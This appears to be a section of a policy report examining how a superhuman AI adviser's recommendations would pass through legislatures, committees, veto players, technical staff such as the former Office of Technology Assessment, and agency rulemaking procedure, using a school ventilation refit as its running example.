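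Each service is to set up its own part of the new command, according to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Army announced an autonomous warfare command in October and ordered the creation of autonomous units, according to Aviation Week's *Debrief*. Yet the start-up money was to come from a bill that Congress might not pass, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*. In early December the Pentagon was still setting near-term deadlines to firm up the plan, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

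The Army has made a small start on the careers that Rosen's theory emphasizes. About 30 soldiers were training as drone specialists in Arizona in August (Nieberg 2026, *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*). In October the Army created a job for robotics technicians, who will advise commanders on using autonomous systems (Fletcher 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). If Rosen is right, creating these jobs matters less than whether the people in them can eventually become commanders.

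The American military has adopted AI much faster where it speeds up existing work. One example is target processing, where adopting AI didn't require anyone to give up equipment such as helicopters. Steckler cites an intelligence official who said that image-recognition software raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

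### When outside advice changed doctrine

Outside advice changed doctrine where a senior officer with authority already wanted something close to it. Dowding commanded the fighters that Inskip funded, and Howze's board gave McNamara a plan that Army aviators had been working towards for years. By contrast, supporters of counterinsurgency mostly ran small, marginal Army units. Ukraine is a partial exception, since change there began among junior soldiers and volunteers, but the country was losing territory at the time.

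Danger makes a service more likely to accept advice only if the service and its advisers fear the same thing. The RAF could hardly ignore German bombers, but the Army in 1961 could sincerely believe that Kennedy was worried about the wrong kind of war. Money that a service cannot redirect is enough to change its equipment, as happened with MRAP armored vehicles, but the service may not keep the equipment after the emergency unless officers can advance their careers by working with it.

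A superhuman adviser could have told the RAF about radar years earlier, designed the filter rooms and the trials, and found Dowding, who was running the RAF's research. But the cabinet would probably have bought neither the radar nor the fighters if the adviser had given the same advice in 1926, just after Britain and France had signed a treaty that calmed fears of a French attack.

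## Committee jurisdictions and veto points in legislatures

Ministers can start some of the ventilation refit on their own authority, but they need the legislature to approve new money and legal duties. In the United States Congress, committees do most of the work on a bill before the full chamber votes. Committees can also stop the bill, as can people at several later stages. Political scientists call each of these stages a veto point.

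### How a bill reaches a committee

The rules of the House of Representatives list its permanent committees and the subjects each one handles. When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker sends it to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it, following the advice of the parliamentarian, a non-partisan expert on precedent. One committee normally takes the lead. The others receive the bill for a period the Speaker sets and may consider only "such provisions as fall within the jurisdiction of the committee concerned" (official wording, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *House Committee on Homeland Security*). The Senate usually sends a bill only to the committee whose subject predominates.

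The House rules mostly define committee jurisdictions by broad subject instead of by agency or program. Several committees can therefore claim different aspects of one subject, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*. CRS's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* gives the example of trade, where one committee has "foreign commerce generally", another "international economic policy" and a third "reciprocal trade agreements".

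An American version of the refit would have the same problem. The education committee would claim jurisdiction over the schools, Energy and Commerce over the health effects of indoor air, and Transportation and Infrastructure over federal office buildings. A tax credit for landlords would also involve Ways and Means, which writes tax law.

### How committees win and defend turf

*The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (King 1994) distinguished the jurisdiction written in the rules from "common law" jurisdiction, which committees build up through precedent. Once the parliamentarian sends a bill on a new subject to one committee, similar bills go there too. According to *House Committee Referrals*, the same committee usually also gets later amendments to the law.

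A committee chair who wants jurisdiction over a new subject can hold hearings on it and have a member introduce a bill worded to resemble the committee's existing work. In *Turf Wars* (1997), King found that House committees gained jurisdiction through the precedents set when such bills were referred to them, not through the formal reforms of 1946, 1974 and 1980. He attributed the changes both to members seeking electoral advantage and to the parliamentarians who decide where ambiguous bills go.

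Committees defend their jurisdictions just as hard. The Congressional Research Service quotes one House committee chairman as saying, "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs." Committees do settle some boundaries by written agreement, which the Speaker and parliamentarian usually respect.

These contests can alter a recommendation before any committee has discussed it. In de Figueiredo's model in *Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes* (2011), members sometimes propose a different policy from the one they want so that their committee will have jurisdiction. A member of Ways and Means might turn the refit into a tax credit. An ordinary tax credit is worth nothing to a public school, because the school pays no income tax. However, de Figueiredo concluded that fights over jurisdiction generally make policy more moderate,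 so they may sometimes improve a bill.

A committee chair can benefit from controlling a subject without passing any laws on it, because hearings attract journalists, lobbyists and donors. Passing a bill takes weeks of the committee's time, and the chair has to share the credit with every other committee involved. It can therefore make sense for a chair to fight for jurisdiction over a subject but put little effort into passing a particular bill. When a recommendation crosses several committees, many of them may claim jurisdiction over it without any of them working to get it passed.

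A bill sent to several committees has more chances to get stuck. If seven committees each had an independent 80% chance of finishing their part in time, all seven would finish only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). The Speaker can improve these odds by setting deadlines, and committees can waive their claims. A majority of the House can also sign a petition to take a bill away from a committee, although this rarely succeeds. But party leaders will use their powers only if they care about the bill, and they may not care much about one on classroom air.

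### Veto players on a line

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) compares countries by how easily they can change policy. It defines a veto player as a person or group that must agree before policy can change. In the United States, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president, though two-thirds of each chamber can override the president. Committees have a weaker veto because the full chamber can overrule them.

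Suppose three veto players must agree on yearly spending on air quality in schools. One wants to spend $2 billion, another $5 billion and the third $9 billion, and each prefers whichever option is closer to their own figure. The government now spends $4 billion, and an AI recommends $6 billion. All three accept the AI's account of what the extra money would buy. The player who wants $2 billion still refuses, because $6 billion is further from that figure than $4 billion is.

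Any existing level between $2 billion and $9 billion is stuck in the same way, because an increase would make the first player worse off and a cut would make the third worse off. But if the government were spending $12 billion, all three would want to spend less.

| Player's ideal | Prefers to $4 billion | Prefers to $12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Between 0 and 4 | Anything below 12 |
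| $5 billion | Between 4 and 6 | Anything below 12 |
| $9 billion | Between 4 and 14 | Between 6 and 12 |
| All three | Nothing | Between 6 and 12 |

The last row gives the winset, Tsebelis's term for the policies that can replace the present one. The player who wants $5 billion does not affect it in either column, because the other two already rule out everything this player would. A fourth player at $7 billion would not affect it either, but one at $1 billion would extend the stuck range. The number of veto players therefore matters less than how far apart they are.

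The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. Starting from $12 billion, the first player would propose slightly more than $6 billion, while the third would propose $9 billion. Either proposal could pass, and the new level would then be stuck too.

According to *Veto players in presidential regimes*, veto player theory assumes that nobody will resist a proposal that improves on current policy for every veto player. This assumption is optimistic, because the garbage can model gives good reason to think such a proposal might just wait in a queue.

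### What an adviser can change

Suppose the law refunds whatever schools spend on heating and ventilation, rather than setting a spending level. Officials believe this costs $4 billion a year. The AI proves that it will cost $12 billion once every school has learned how to claim. The three players still want what they wanted before, but a bill to cap spending at $7 billion can now pass, though it would have failed when they believed the figure was $4 billion.

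Correcting a large error doesn't always change the law. If the AI had found that the true cost was $8 billion, the officials would still have been badly wrong, but the law would have stayed the same because $8 billion is also within the stuck range. Accurate information can even end an agreement. If everyone believed that the law cost $12 billion and the AI proved that it cost $4 billion, the players would no longer agree on a change.

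Uncertainty about a proposal can also prevent agreement. Suppose the present law costs $12 billion, and the player who wants $9 billion has a loss equal to the square of the distance from that figure, so large misses count disproportionately. The present law gives a loss of 3² = 9. A reform certain to cost $7 billion gives a loss of 2² = 4, so the player accepts it. If the reform is equally likely to cost $4 billion or $10 billion, the average cost is still $7 billion, but the average loss is (5² + 1²)/2 = 13, so the player refuses. An adviser who could identify a reform certain to cost $7 billion would make agreement possible.

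As with the four ministries, information can't remove a conflict of interest. The player who wants to spend $2 billion may still prefer to spend it on roads. Someone could offer this player a road in return, but that would be a bargain, not a correction of fact. In real legislatures, disagreements over interests and over facts are hard to tell apart, partly because a member who dislikes a bill for selfish reasons will usually claim to doubt the figures. Proving the figures right would at least make that excuse harder to use.

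### Committees as suppliers of expertise

The political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued in 1987 that legislatures have committees largely to reduce uncertainty. In their model, nobody knows exactly what a bill will do unless the committee studies it. A committee that expects the full chamber to rewrite its bill has less reason to study it or share what it learns. The chamber may therefore agree to vote on the bill without amending it. The bill will then be somewhat closer to what the committee wants, but members will have a better idea of what they are voting for. Gilligan and Krehbiel later showed that a committee with members on opposite sides of an issue can be especially informative, because each side can check the other.

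An older theory holds that committees exist so that members can control the subjects their voters care about most. Farm-state members, for example, get the agriculture committee and leave other committees to other members. The evidence for this theory is mixed. Krehbiel found in 1990 that most committees' members had views close to those of the whole chamber, but John Londregan and James Snyder used different methods in 1994 and found more exceptions.

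If committees mainly supply expertise, as the first theory holds, a superhuman AI available to every member would remove much of the reason to defer to them, and the chamber could amend their bills freely without losing information. This could matter a good deal in Congress, which closed its own technical advisory office in 1995. If committees mainly protect local interests, as the second theory holds, their members would use the AI to argue for those interests. Even under the first theory, chairs would keep their formal powers after the original reason for them was gone, so they could still decline to schedule a bill that every member knew to be good.

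### Parliaments with fewer veto players

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons faces far fewer vetoes than an American president. Party discipline usually makes the cabinet and its majority act as one, and the House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them. If the cabinet and its majority want to spend $5 billion on school air, they can do so whatever the previous figure was.

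Parliamentary systems differ widely, however. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* points out that parties typically acquire a veto when they join a coalition. Suppose two parties govern together, and one wants to spend $5 billion and the other $9 billion. They could agree to raise spending from $4 billion to just under $6 billion, but if it were already $7 billion, they couldn't agree to change it. In a 1999 study of labour laws in Western Europe, Tsebelis found that governments passed fewer important laws when their parties were further apart.

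Ganghof (2003), in a critical review of research on veto players, distinguished studies that measure what these players want from studies that assume it. The difference matters because a researcher who assumes preferences after a bill has failed can usually find someone whose supposed preferences explain the failure.

When few actors can veto a policy, a government can easily adopt good advice but can also easily drop it. A later government that wanted $2 billion for something else could cut the refit's maintenance budget, leaving the fans in the classrooms with nobody to replace their filters. Having few vetoes also doesn't guarantee action. England still has no enforceable standards for indoor air, even though one party or another has had a Commons majority since the working group on indoor air began meeting in 2021.

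### Congress and the oversight of homeland security

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, published its report in July 2004. One of its 41 recommendations was that Congress create "a single, principal point of oversight and review for homeland security". Congress had assembled the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from all or part of 22 organizations, and the commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees before which the department's leaders appeared. The commissioners considered this recommendation one of their most important, according to O'Hara (2019), in *Turf Wars*, who described it as the one exception to the government's having addressed the vast majority of their advice. (How fully it carried out the rest is a separate question.)

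Congress carried out a distorted version of the advice. Each chamber had already put most of the department's yearly funding under a single appropriations subcommittee in 2003. In 2005 the House made its temporary homeland security committee permanent. The rule quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Report 118-967* gives the committee jurisdiction over "overall homeland security policy" and the department's organization and general management. But other House committees kept jurisdiction over important parts of the department's work, including the Coast Guard and most immigration law. The Senate added homeland security to the name and duties of an existing committee, but left the Coast Guard, airport security and immigration with others.

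The number of committees overseeing DHS did not fall much, if at all. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported around 2017 that the department had answered to 80 to 120 committees and subcommittees over the previous 15 years. It blamed the original committees for refusing to give up power. There seems to be no comparable count for the Congress of 2025 and 2026, but committees still share jurisdiction. For example, wtfvote.us lists a bill on a partnership between Michigan and Canada that went to Foreign Affairs, Ways and Means, and Homeland Security.

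These counts overstate the problem in one respect, because most of the bodies could not have blocked a bill. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral* distinguishes the authority to send bills to the full chamber from the authority to review or investigate, and notes that committees' oversight powers overlap more than their powers over bills. The figure of 88 is therefore a better measure of how many bodies could take up officials' time than of how many could block a bill. Overlapping oversight can also be useful, since one committee may notice a failure that another has missed.

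Better information would not have resolved the conflict over the commission's advice. Any member of Congress could understand the problem, and the commission had the public's attention and members from both parties. But each transfer of jurisdiction would have taken authority from an existing committee chair, and no president could order the change because each chamber writes its own rules. Even if a superhuman adviser had calculated how many working hours the department lost to duplicate hearings, the chair responsible for the Coast Guard would still have wanted to keep that jurisdiction. The chair would also have had a reasonable argument for keeping it, since the Coast Guard rescues sailors and enforces fishing laws as well as guarding ports.

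The political scientist David C. King told a House subcommittee that it could do no better than to lock three experts on House procedure in a room and promise to adopt whatever they recommended (*Statement by Professor David C. King*, 2003). King was probably half joking, but the promise is the important part, because members would have to make it before they knew who would lose. The Atlantic Council (2020) suggested smaller steps that left jurisdictions alone for the time being, such as giving the homeland security committees some members from other committees. Committees would accept this more easily because none of them would lose a subject, but officials would still have many committees to satisfy.

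### Who claims AI legislation

The number of congressional committees with a claim to jurisdiction over AI in 2025 and 2026 depends on what one counts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025, updated May 2026) lists 15, eight in the Senate and seven in the House. The list is incomplete, because bills recorded in the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* also went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee and to four other House committees, which brings the total to at least 20. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* puts the total at more than two dozen.

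The American Leadership in AI Act shows how many committees can claim jurisdiction over good advice. A bipartisan House task force on AI, with 24 members from 20 committees, produced 89 recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Lieu, Obernolte Roll Out Legislative Package to Shape US AI Policy*. Its co-chairs, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, then put more than 20 proposals into the bill, which went to seven House committees because it covered matters including school courses, tax credits and deepfakes.

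The bill would also establish a federal centre for AI standards. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee approved a separate, narrower bill from Obernolte to put that centre into law. A proposal that falls within one committee's jurisdiction evidently has an easier start, although this one may also have moved faster because it was less controversial.

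Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, blames rivalry between committees for the lack of a law on the most advanced AI systems. The article summarizes New York Times reporting and says four such bills stalled in committee. But it also describes disagreements about whether safety tests should be compulsory and whether federal rules should override state laws. President Trump, whose signature a bill would normally need, has resisted broad federal regulation.

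The party leaders in the House disagree about whether Congress should act at all. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported in September that the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted AI companies to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for Congress to act immediately. Merging committees would not settle this disagreement, but better advice might settle part of it, because Johnson's argument that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China is partly a claim of fact. If an AI proved that the lack of regulation would lead to a disaster both leaders wanted to avoid, they would be in the position of the three players who discovered they were spending $12 billion.

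Some senators want a select committee on AI. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from Senator Gallego's office, describes one that could demand evidence and would produce legislative recommendations. In a November letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee that could "complement" the existing ones. Such a committee would have time to work on AI legislation and promote it, but the older committees would still receive the bills if they kept their jurisdictions. The House's homeland security committee began as a select committee in 2003, and the older committees kept much of their jurisdiction when the House made it permanent.

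## The technical staff a government needs to use advice

A committee chair who wants to pass the ventilation refit needs a staff member who can follow the AI's airflow figures and notice when a lobbyist misquotes them. In 1990 the business scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term "absorptive capacity" for an organization's ability to recognize, understand and apply knowledge from outside. They argued that this ability depends largely on what people in the organization already know about the subject. For example, a chemist can quickly see the importance of a rival's new catalyst that an accountant would probably miss.

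Cohen and Levinthal argued that a company's researchers produce inventions and also keep the company able to use inventions made elsewhere. A company that closes its research department may not notice the outside inventions it is missing, because finding them was part of the department's work. Knowledge also has to spread within the organization, so a specialist whom no manager consults adds little. The idea applies fairly well to governments, although a company that keeps missing good ideas tends to lose customers, and a ministry faces less pressure of that kind.

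A government can have advice without understanding it or being able to act on it. Any ministry can get the AI's memo on school ventilation by asking for it. To understand the memo, the ministry needs someone who knows why a fan delivers less air through forty metres of bent duct than its catalogue rating. To act on it, the ministry needs people with the authority to sign contracts, enter schools and refuse to pay for bad work. England's building engineers, for example, understand indoor air very well but can't order anyone to improve it.

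### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had an office dedicated to helping members understand technical questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, members created it in 1972 after complaining since the 1960s that they had to judge scientific programs on the word of the scientists who would spend the money. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set its policies and appointed its director. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped its staff at 143 for its last decade, and OTA used contractors to supplement them. It produced about 750 reports, background papers and other documents.

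A study began when a committee chair, the board or the director asked for one. The staff appointed a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another, hired contractors for parts of the analysis and sent the work to outside reviewers. A full report could take 18 months or more, and it set out options without recommending any. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 2006 that members of Congress often do not want anyone to tell them what to do. If so, they might prefer an AI that compared four ways of improving school air to one that told them to do the refit.

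The effects of OTA's study of lie detectors are fairly easy to trace. The Reagan administration wanted to give polygraph tests to many more federal employees. In 1983 OTA reviewed the research and found some evidence for using the test to investigate a specific crime, but very little for using it to screen staff.

Arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose the test is right 90% of the time for both honest and dishonest people. An employer who screens 1,000 staff, 10 of them thieves, would catch 9 thieves and wrongly accuse 99 honest people, so only about 8% of those who fail are guilty. If the police test 20 suspects, 10 of them guilty, they would catch 9 and wrongly accuse 1, so 90% of those who fail are guilty. A member who had heard only that the test was 90% accurate could easily have supported screening.

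In 1988 Congress passed a law that made much the same distinction. It stops most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs but lets them test an employee they reasonably suspect of a particular theft. It exempts government employers, although the debate had begun over government employees, so Congress followed the advice only for private companies. Unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned against the tests, so OTA was not the only cause of the law.

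OTA took most of a decade to earn the trust of members of Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) recounts that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over. Board members had their own aides working inside it. The board then stopped hiring staff and choosing panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept OTA out of partisan fights. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper sceptical of President Reagan's planned missile shield, and OTA refused. In 1988 an Associated Press headline called the office a "nonpartisan player", though Senator Jesse Helms called its work on the shield "pernicious and distorted".

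### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to cut government, starting with Congress itself. They stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) the next year. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the House bill, said that OTA had "done a good job" but that other agencies could do the same work. A proposal to move a smaller version of OTA into the Congressional Research Service did not become law. The Harvard Ash Center (2024) called the saving "largely symbolic".

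Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, traced OTA's fate to the structure of Congress. Experts who work for a president have one boss and can do well by taking that boss's side. OTA worked for many committees whose members opposed one another, so it protected itself by staying neutral. Neutrality kept it trusted, but also meant that no party or faction would lose an ally if OTA closed. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes Bimber as observing that OTA's contribution was less "formalized or institutionalized" than those of Congress's other support agencies. The budget process depends on the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of what bills will cost, for example, whereas Congress could pass any bill without an OTA report.

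There are other explanations. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* saying Republicans opposed reviving OTA mainly because they thought it was biased. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, complained that its reports often arrived well after decisions had been made. The Federation of American Scientists blames a lack of demand, because too few members used the office. The rules probably contributed, since an ordinary member could not commission a study directly.

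Bimber's argument seems better at explaining why so few members of Congress defended the Office of Technology Assessment than why others attacked it. It also suggests that an AI adviser would be safer from abolition if some procedure required its work. For instance, a legislature might refuse to vote on a school building bill until it had an estimate of the bill's effect on air quality.

### Replacements and attempts at revival

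Congress first turned to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, but it was soon using them no more than it had before. It then asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to take up technology assessment. GAO published only 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020. OTA produced 750 publications, but many were short, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. In 2019 GAO set up a larger science team, which it planned to expand from 49 people to as many as 140.

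Meanwhile, Congress had fewer staff to read these reports. In a study Congress requested, the National Academy of Public Administration found that the number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. It recommended a new office to build Congress's ability to absorb technical advice, partly by helping committees hire science advisers. It did not assess whether to restore OTA, because it thought Congress had already chosen GAO for the job. In the year of the study, the House voted $6 million to restart OTA, but the final budget included nothing for it. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) attributed this largely to the academy's findings.

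Only Democrats sponsored revival bills in the next two Congresses, according to CSRL (2026), and the number of co-sponsors fell from 31 to 11. A new bill in October 2026 has a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte. The proposed Congressional Office of Technology would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). The bill specifies no funding, and its sponsors introduced it with about two months left in the congressional calendar, so they will probably have to reintroduce it in January.

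Congress could restart OTA without the bill, because it never repealed the 1972 law that created the office. In November, a group of research and advocacy organizations asked party leaders for $20 million to do so (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter*, 2026). They argued that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could not replace OTA because their culture and mission are too different. They also complained that Congress relies on technical facts from the companies and agencies it is supposed to check.

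### AI use in the executive branch

Federal agencies employ far more technical experts than Congress does. In April 2025 Vaintrob argued that the agencies were nevertheless falling behind private companies in using AI, and that the gap would probably widen. Companies that use AI well earn money and gain experience, which makes the next system easier to adopt. If AI progress also accelerates, an agency that stays two years behind will fall further behind in ability each year. Vaintrob also worried that a slow government might rush to catch up after a crisis, with no time to test what it was installing.

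Newer figures from Gallup's surveys of American workers in the last quarter of 2025 support only part of this argument (Makridis, *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*).

| | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Use it daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |
| Say their organization has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |

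The first row makes the government look somewhat better than it should, because a larger share of its employees work at desks, where AI is easiest to use. The survey's public sector also includes state employees, while Vaintrob was writing about federal agencies. Even so, public employees' use had risen from 28% in mid-2024, and there was no sign of a wide gap between the sectors in whether people used AI at all.

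Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses of AI that federal agencies reported for 2025, five times as many as in 2023. Clearer reporting rules account for some of the increase, and nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier. Contractors were involved in building 72% of the systems in full use for which agencies reported who built them. The government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. Makridis cites figures showing that under 0.3% of public-sector job advertisements were related to AI, compared with under 2% of all job advertisements. Agencies must also start planning each budget a year and a half before the year it covers, so the AI they plan for may be obsolete by the time that year begins.

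By the end of 2025, the gap in use had narrowed a good deal, but the gap in expertise, which matters more for absorptive capacity, had not. An official who drafts emails with a chatbot learns something useful, but not how to tell whether a contractor's system works. More than 85% of the high-impact AI systems that agencies had deployed lacked some of the required information about risk management.

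### The federal centre that tests AI models

A government that takes advice from an AI needs people who can test the AI. In the United States, much of this work falls to a small unit of the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its findings on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

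Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in October that three senior officials would move there. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, but both describe the centre's officials moving closer to the White House.

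The change could improve absorptive capacity in one respect, because specialists help little if decision-makers never hear from them. It might also bring the centre more money. But critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that technology companies dislike. CAISSI may gain a powerful patron, which OTA lacked despite its many clients, but lose the trust of everyone else. The bill to put the centre into law, which Roll Call covered in June, would give it a more secure basis and authorize its funding, though a law can't guarantee that a president will want to hear the results.

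### Whether the AI can supply the missing expertise

A superhuman AI might make most of this unnecessary. It could probably do most of OTA's work better than OTA did. It could explain the lie detector arithmetic to a senator in two minutes and keep answering questions until the senator understood. It could answer any member within the hour, whereas OTA took a year and a half and worked for committee chairs. For the refit, it could draft the regulations, write the tender and compare every bid with the drawings. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that people inside an organization must work to make sense of outside knowledge, and the AI could do much of that work.

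Checking is harder to hand over to an AI. If an official asks the AI to check its own plan, a favourable answer gives anyone who already doubted the AI little more reason to trust it. A second AI from another company would help more, unless both had learned the same mistakes. Contractors, unions and the finance ministry would also have AIs that write persuasive memos. A minister who received five equally convincing plans and couldn't tell which one was right would have a 20% chance of choosing it.

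The minister could do much better by following the adviser with the best record, which requires no knowledge of airflow. Ministers already rely on bridge engineers this way. But someone independent has to keep the record and test the advisers, so the government would still need a body like CAISSI even if it needed fewer ventilation experts.

The AI also can't give itself the permissions that officials have:

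- **Authority.** The law says who may issue a regulation, spend public money or close a school. The AI can write the order, but until the law changes an official has to sign it.
- **Clearance.** Staff need security clearances to see secret material, and an agency must approve software before it runs on a secret network. Approval can take a long time however capable the software is. The NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model suggests that agencies can grant it when they want to.
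- **Data access.** To measure how many sick days the refit prevents, someone has to combine schools' attendance records with health records that another ministry holds under different rules. Some building plans may exist only on paper. The AI could draft the agreement to share the records, but both ministries would have to accept it, and someone would have to find and scan the plans.
- **Responsibility.** Legislators can question a minister, and a minister can dismiss an official. Brookings points out that administrators can trace an odd result from an ordinary database step by step, but may be unable to reconstruct why an AI system flagged someone for investigation. A superhuman AI might explain itself far better, but it still couldn't resign.

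A government could grant most of these permissions quickly, and could even employ the AI as agency staff. But the officials who granted them would be answerable for the results, so they would have good reason to want a small human staff who understood the subject. For the refit, that might mean several dozen engineers who could measure the air in classrooms themselves and tell the minister if the contractor's figures were wrong.

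## Legal procedure and the time it takes

Officials who understand the AI's advice and agree with it may still need a new regulation before anyone has to follow it. In 1994, for example, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed an indoor air rule that would have required employers to maintain their ventilation and restrict smoking. The agency received more than 100,000 comments, mostly about smoking, and withdrew the proposal in 2001.

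Agencies use powers given by Congress to write regulations, also called rules, which have the force of law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must normally publish a proposed rule, let the public comment and explain its final decision. Congress, presidents and judges have since added many other requirements.

### The steps of an American rule

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took 93 months on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews important rules from every department. According to The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025), most of these reviews average 60 days.

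| Step | Legal minimum | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and drafting | None | 54 months at OSHA, including the first White House review |
| White House review, before the proposal and again before the final rule | None; the normal limit is 90 days | About 60 days each time |
| Notice and public comment | 30 days at OSHA; the 1946 act sets no number | 30 to 60 days, sometimes followed by hearings |
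| Response to comments and final text | None | Most of the 39 months between proposal and final rule at OSHA |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | Often longer, so that people can prepare |
| Court challenge | None; OSHA's opponents have 60 days to sue | Often a year or more |

The law requires only a few months of waiting, and the rest of the time is spent doing the work or waiting for someone to do it. OSHA has to show that workers face a significant risk and that every affected industry has the technology and the money to comply. Its staff collect much of the evidence by visiting workplaces, usually only where the employer agrees. Designing a survey and getting it approved takes at least a year, and a formal consultation with small businesses adds about eight months.

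Priorities also change with OSHA's leadership. The agency's head typically serves for about three years, so the person who starts a standard will probably have left before it is finished. The nine of the 58 standards with timetables set by Congress or a court took 55 months on average, and the other 49 took about 100. Congress had exempted at least three of the nine from some of the procedure, so the deadlines don't explain the whole difference.

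### Why judges require reasons

A court can strike down an agency rule that it finds "arbitrary" or "capricious". To decide, judges need to see what the agency knew and how it got from the evidence to the rule. In the early 1970s federal judges began to demand much fuller explanations, an approach called hard look review. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in 1983, when it ruled against the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. Officials thought that drivers would detach the belts, but they had not explained why they didn't simply require airbags.

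Judges normally consider only the reasons an agency gave when it made the rule. If the AI produced a better argument a year later for the ventilation refit, the agency's lawyers couldn't use it to defend the rule. "The AI recommended it" would almost certainly fail as a reason, however good the AI's record was.

A superhuman AI should be very good at writing reasons that a judge can follow. In 1992 an appeals court struck down OSHA's new limits for more than 400 air contaminants because OSHA hadn't shown that each substance posed a significant risk and that each limit reduced that risk as far as feasible. The agency had tried to save time by handling all the substances together. An AI could have written a separate justification for each limit, if the evidence existed.

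An agency can't use a legal power that Congress never granted, however good its reasons. *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz, 2025) notes that in 2024 the Supreme Court ended 40 years of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer. OSHA, for example, protects employees, so it could not regulate classrooms for the pupils' sake even with a perfect argument about children's health.

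### Has procedure paralysed rulemaking?

In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had "ossified". In his view, demands from judges, presidents and Congress had made it so slow and costly that agencies abandoned rules or avoided proposing them.

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against 2,718 final rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990. The department's yearly output of proposals and final rules rose by more than half after about 1975, whereas McGarity's argument implies that it should have fallen. The department completed 88% of its proposals, compared with 89% before. Its rules did take longer, and the share that were final within 200 days of the proposal fell from about 80% to about 40%. Even so, about 90% were final within two years, and fewer than 1% took five years.

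The department also explained its rules more fully. A typical National Park Service rule grew from 849 words to 4,014. In a 1959 parks rule, officials said only that they had considered "all relevant matters presented". A 1986 rule about signs and structures in a Washington park came with nearly 6,000 words on the public's comments. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), an earlier study by the same researchers, covered all federal agencies actively writing rules from 1983 to 2006 and also found little support for the ossification thesis.

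Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that these tests missed most of the delay because they measured time only from the proposal. In a study of 90 rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the work before the proposal averaged four years and the work after it averaged one and a half. Pierce also objected that the Interior data mixed trivial rules with important ones. He argued that ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules, perhaps a hundred a year.

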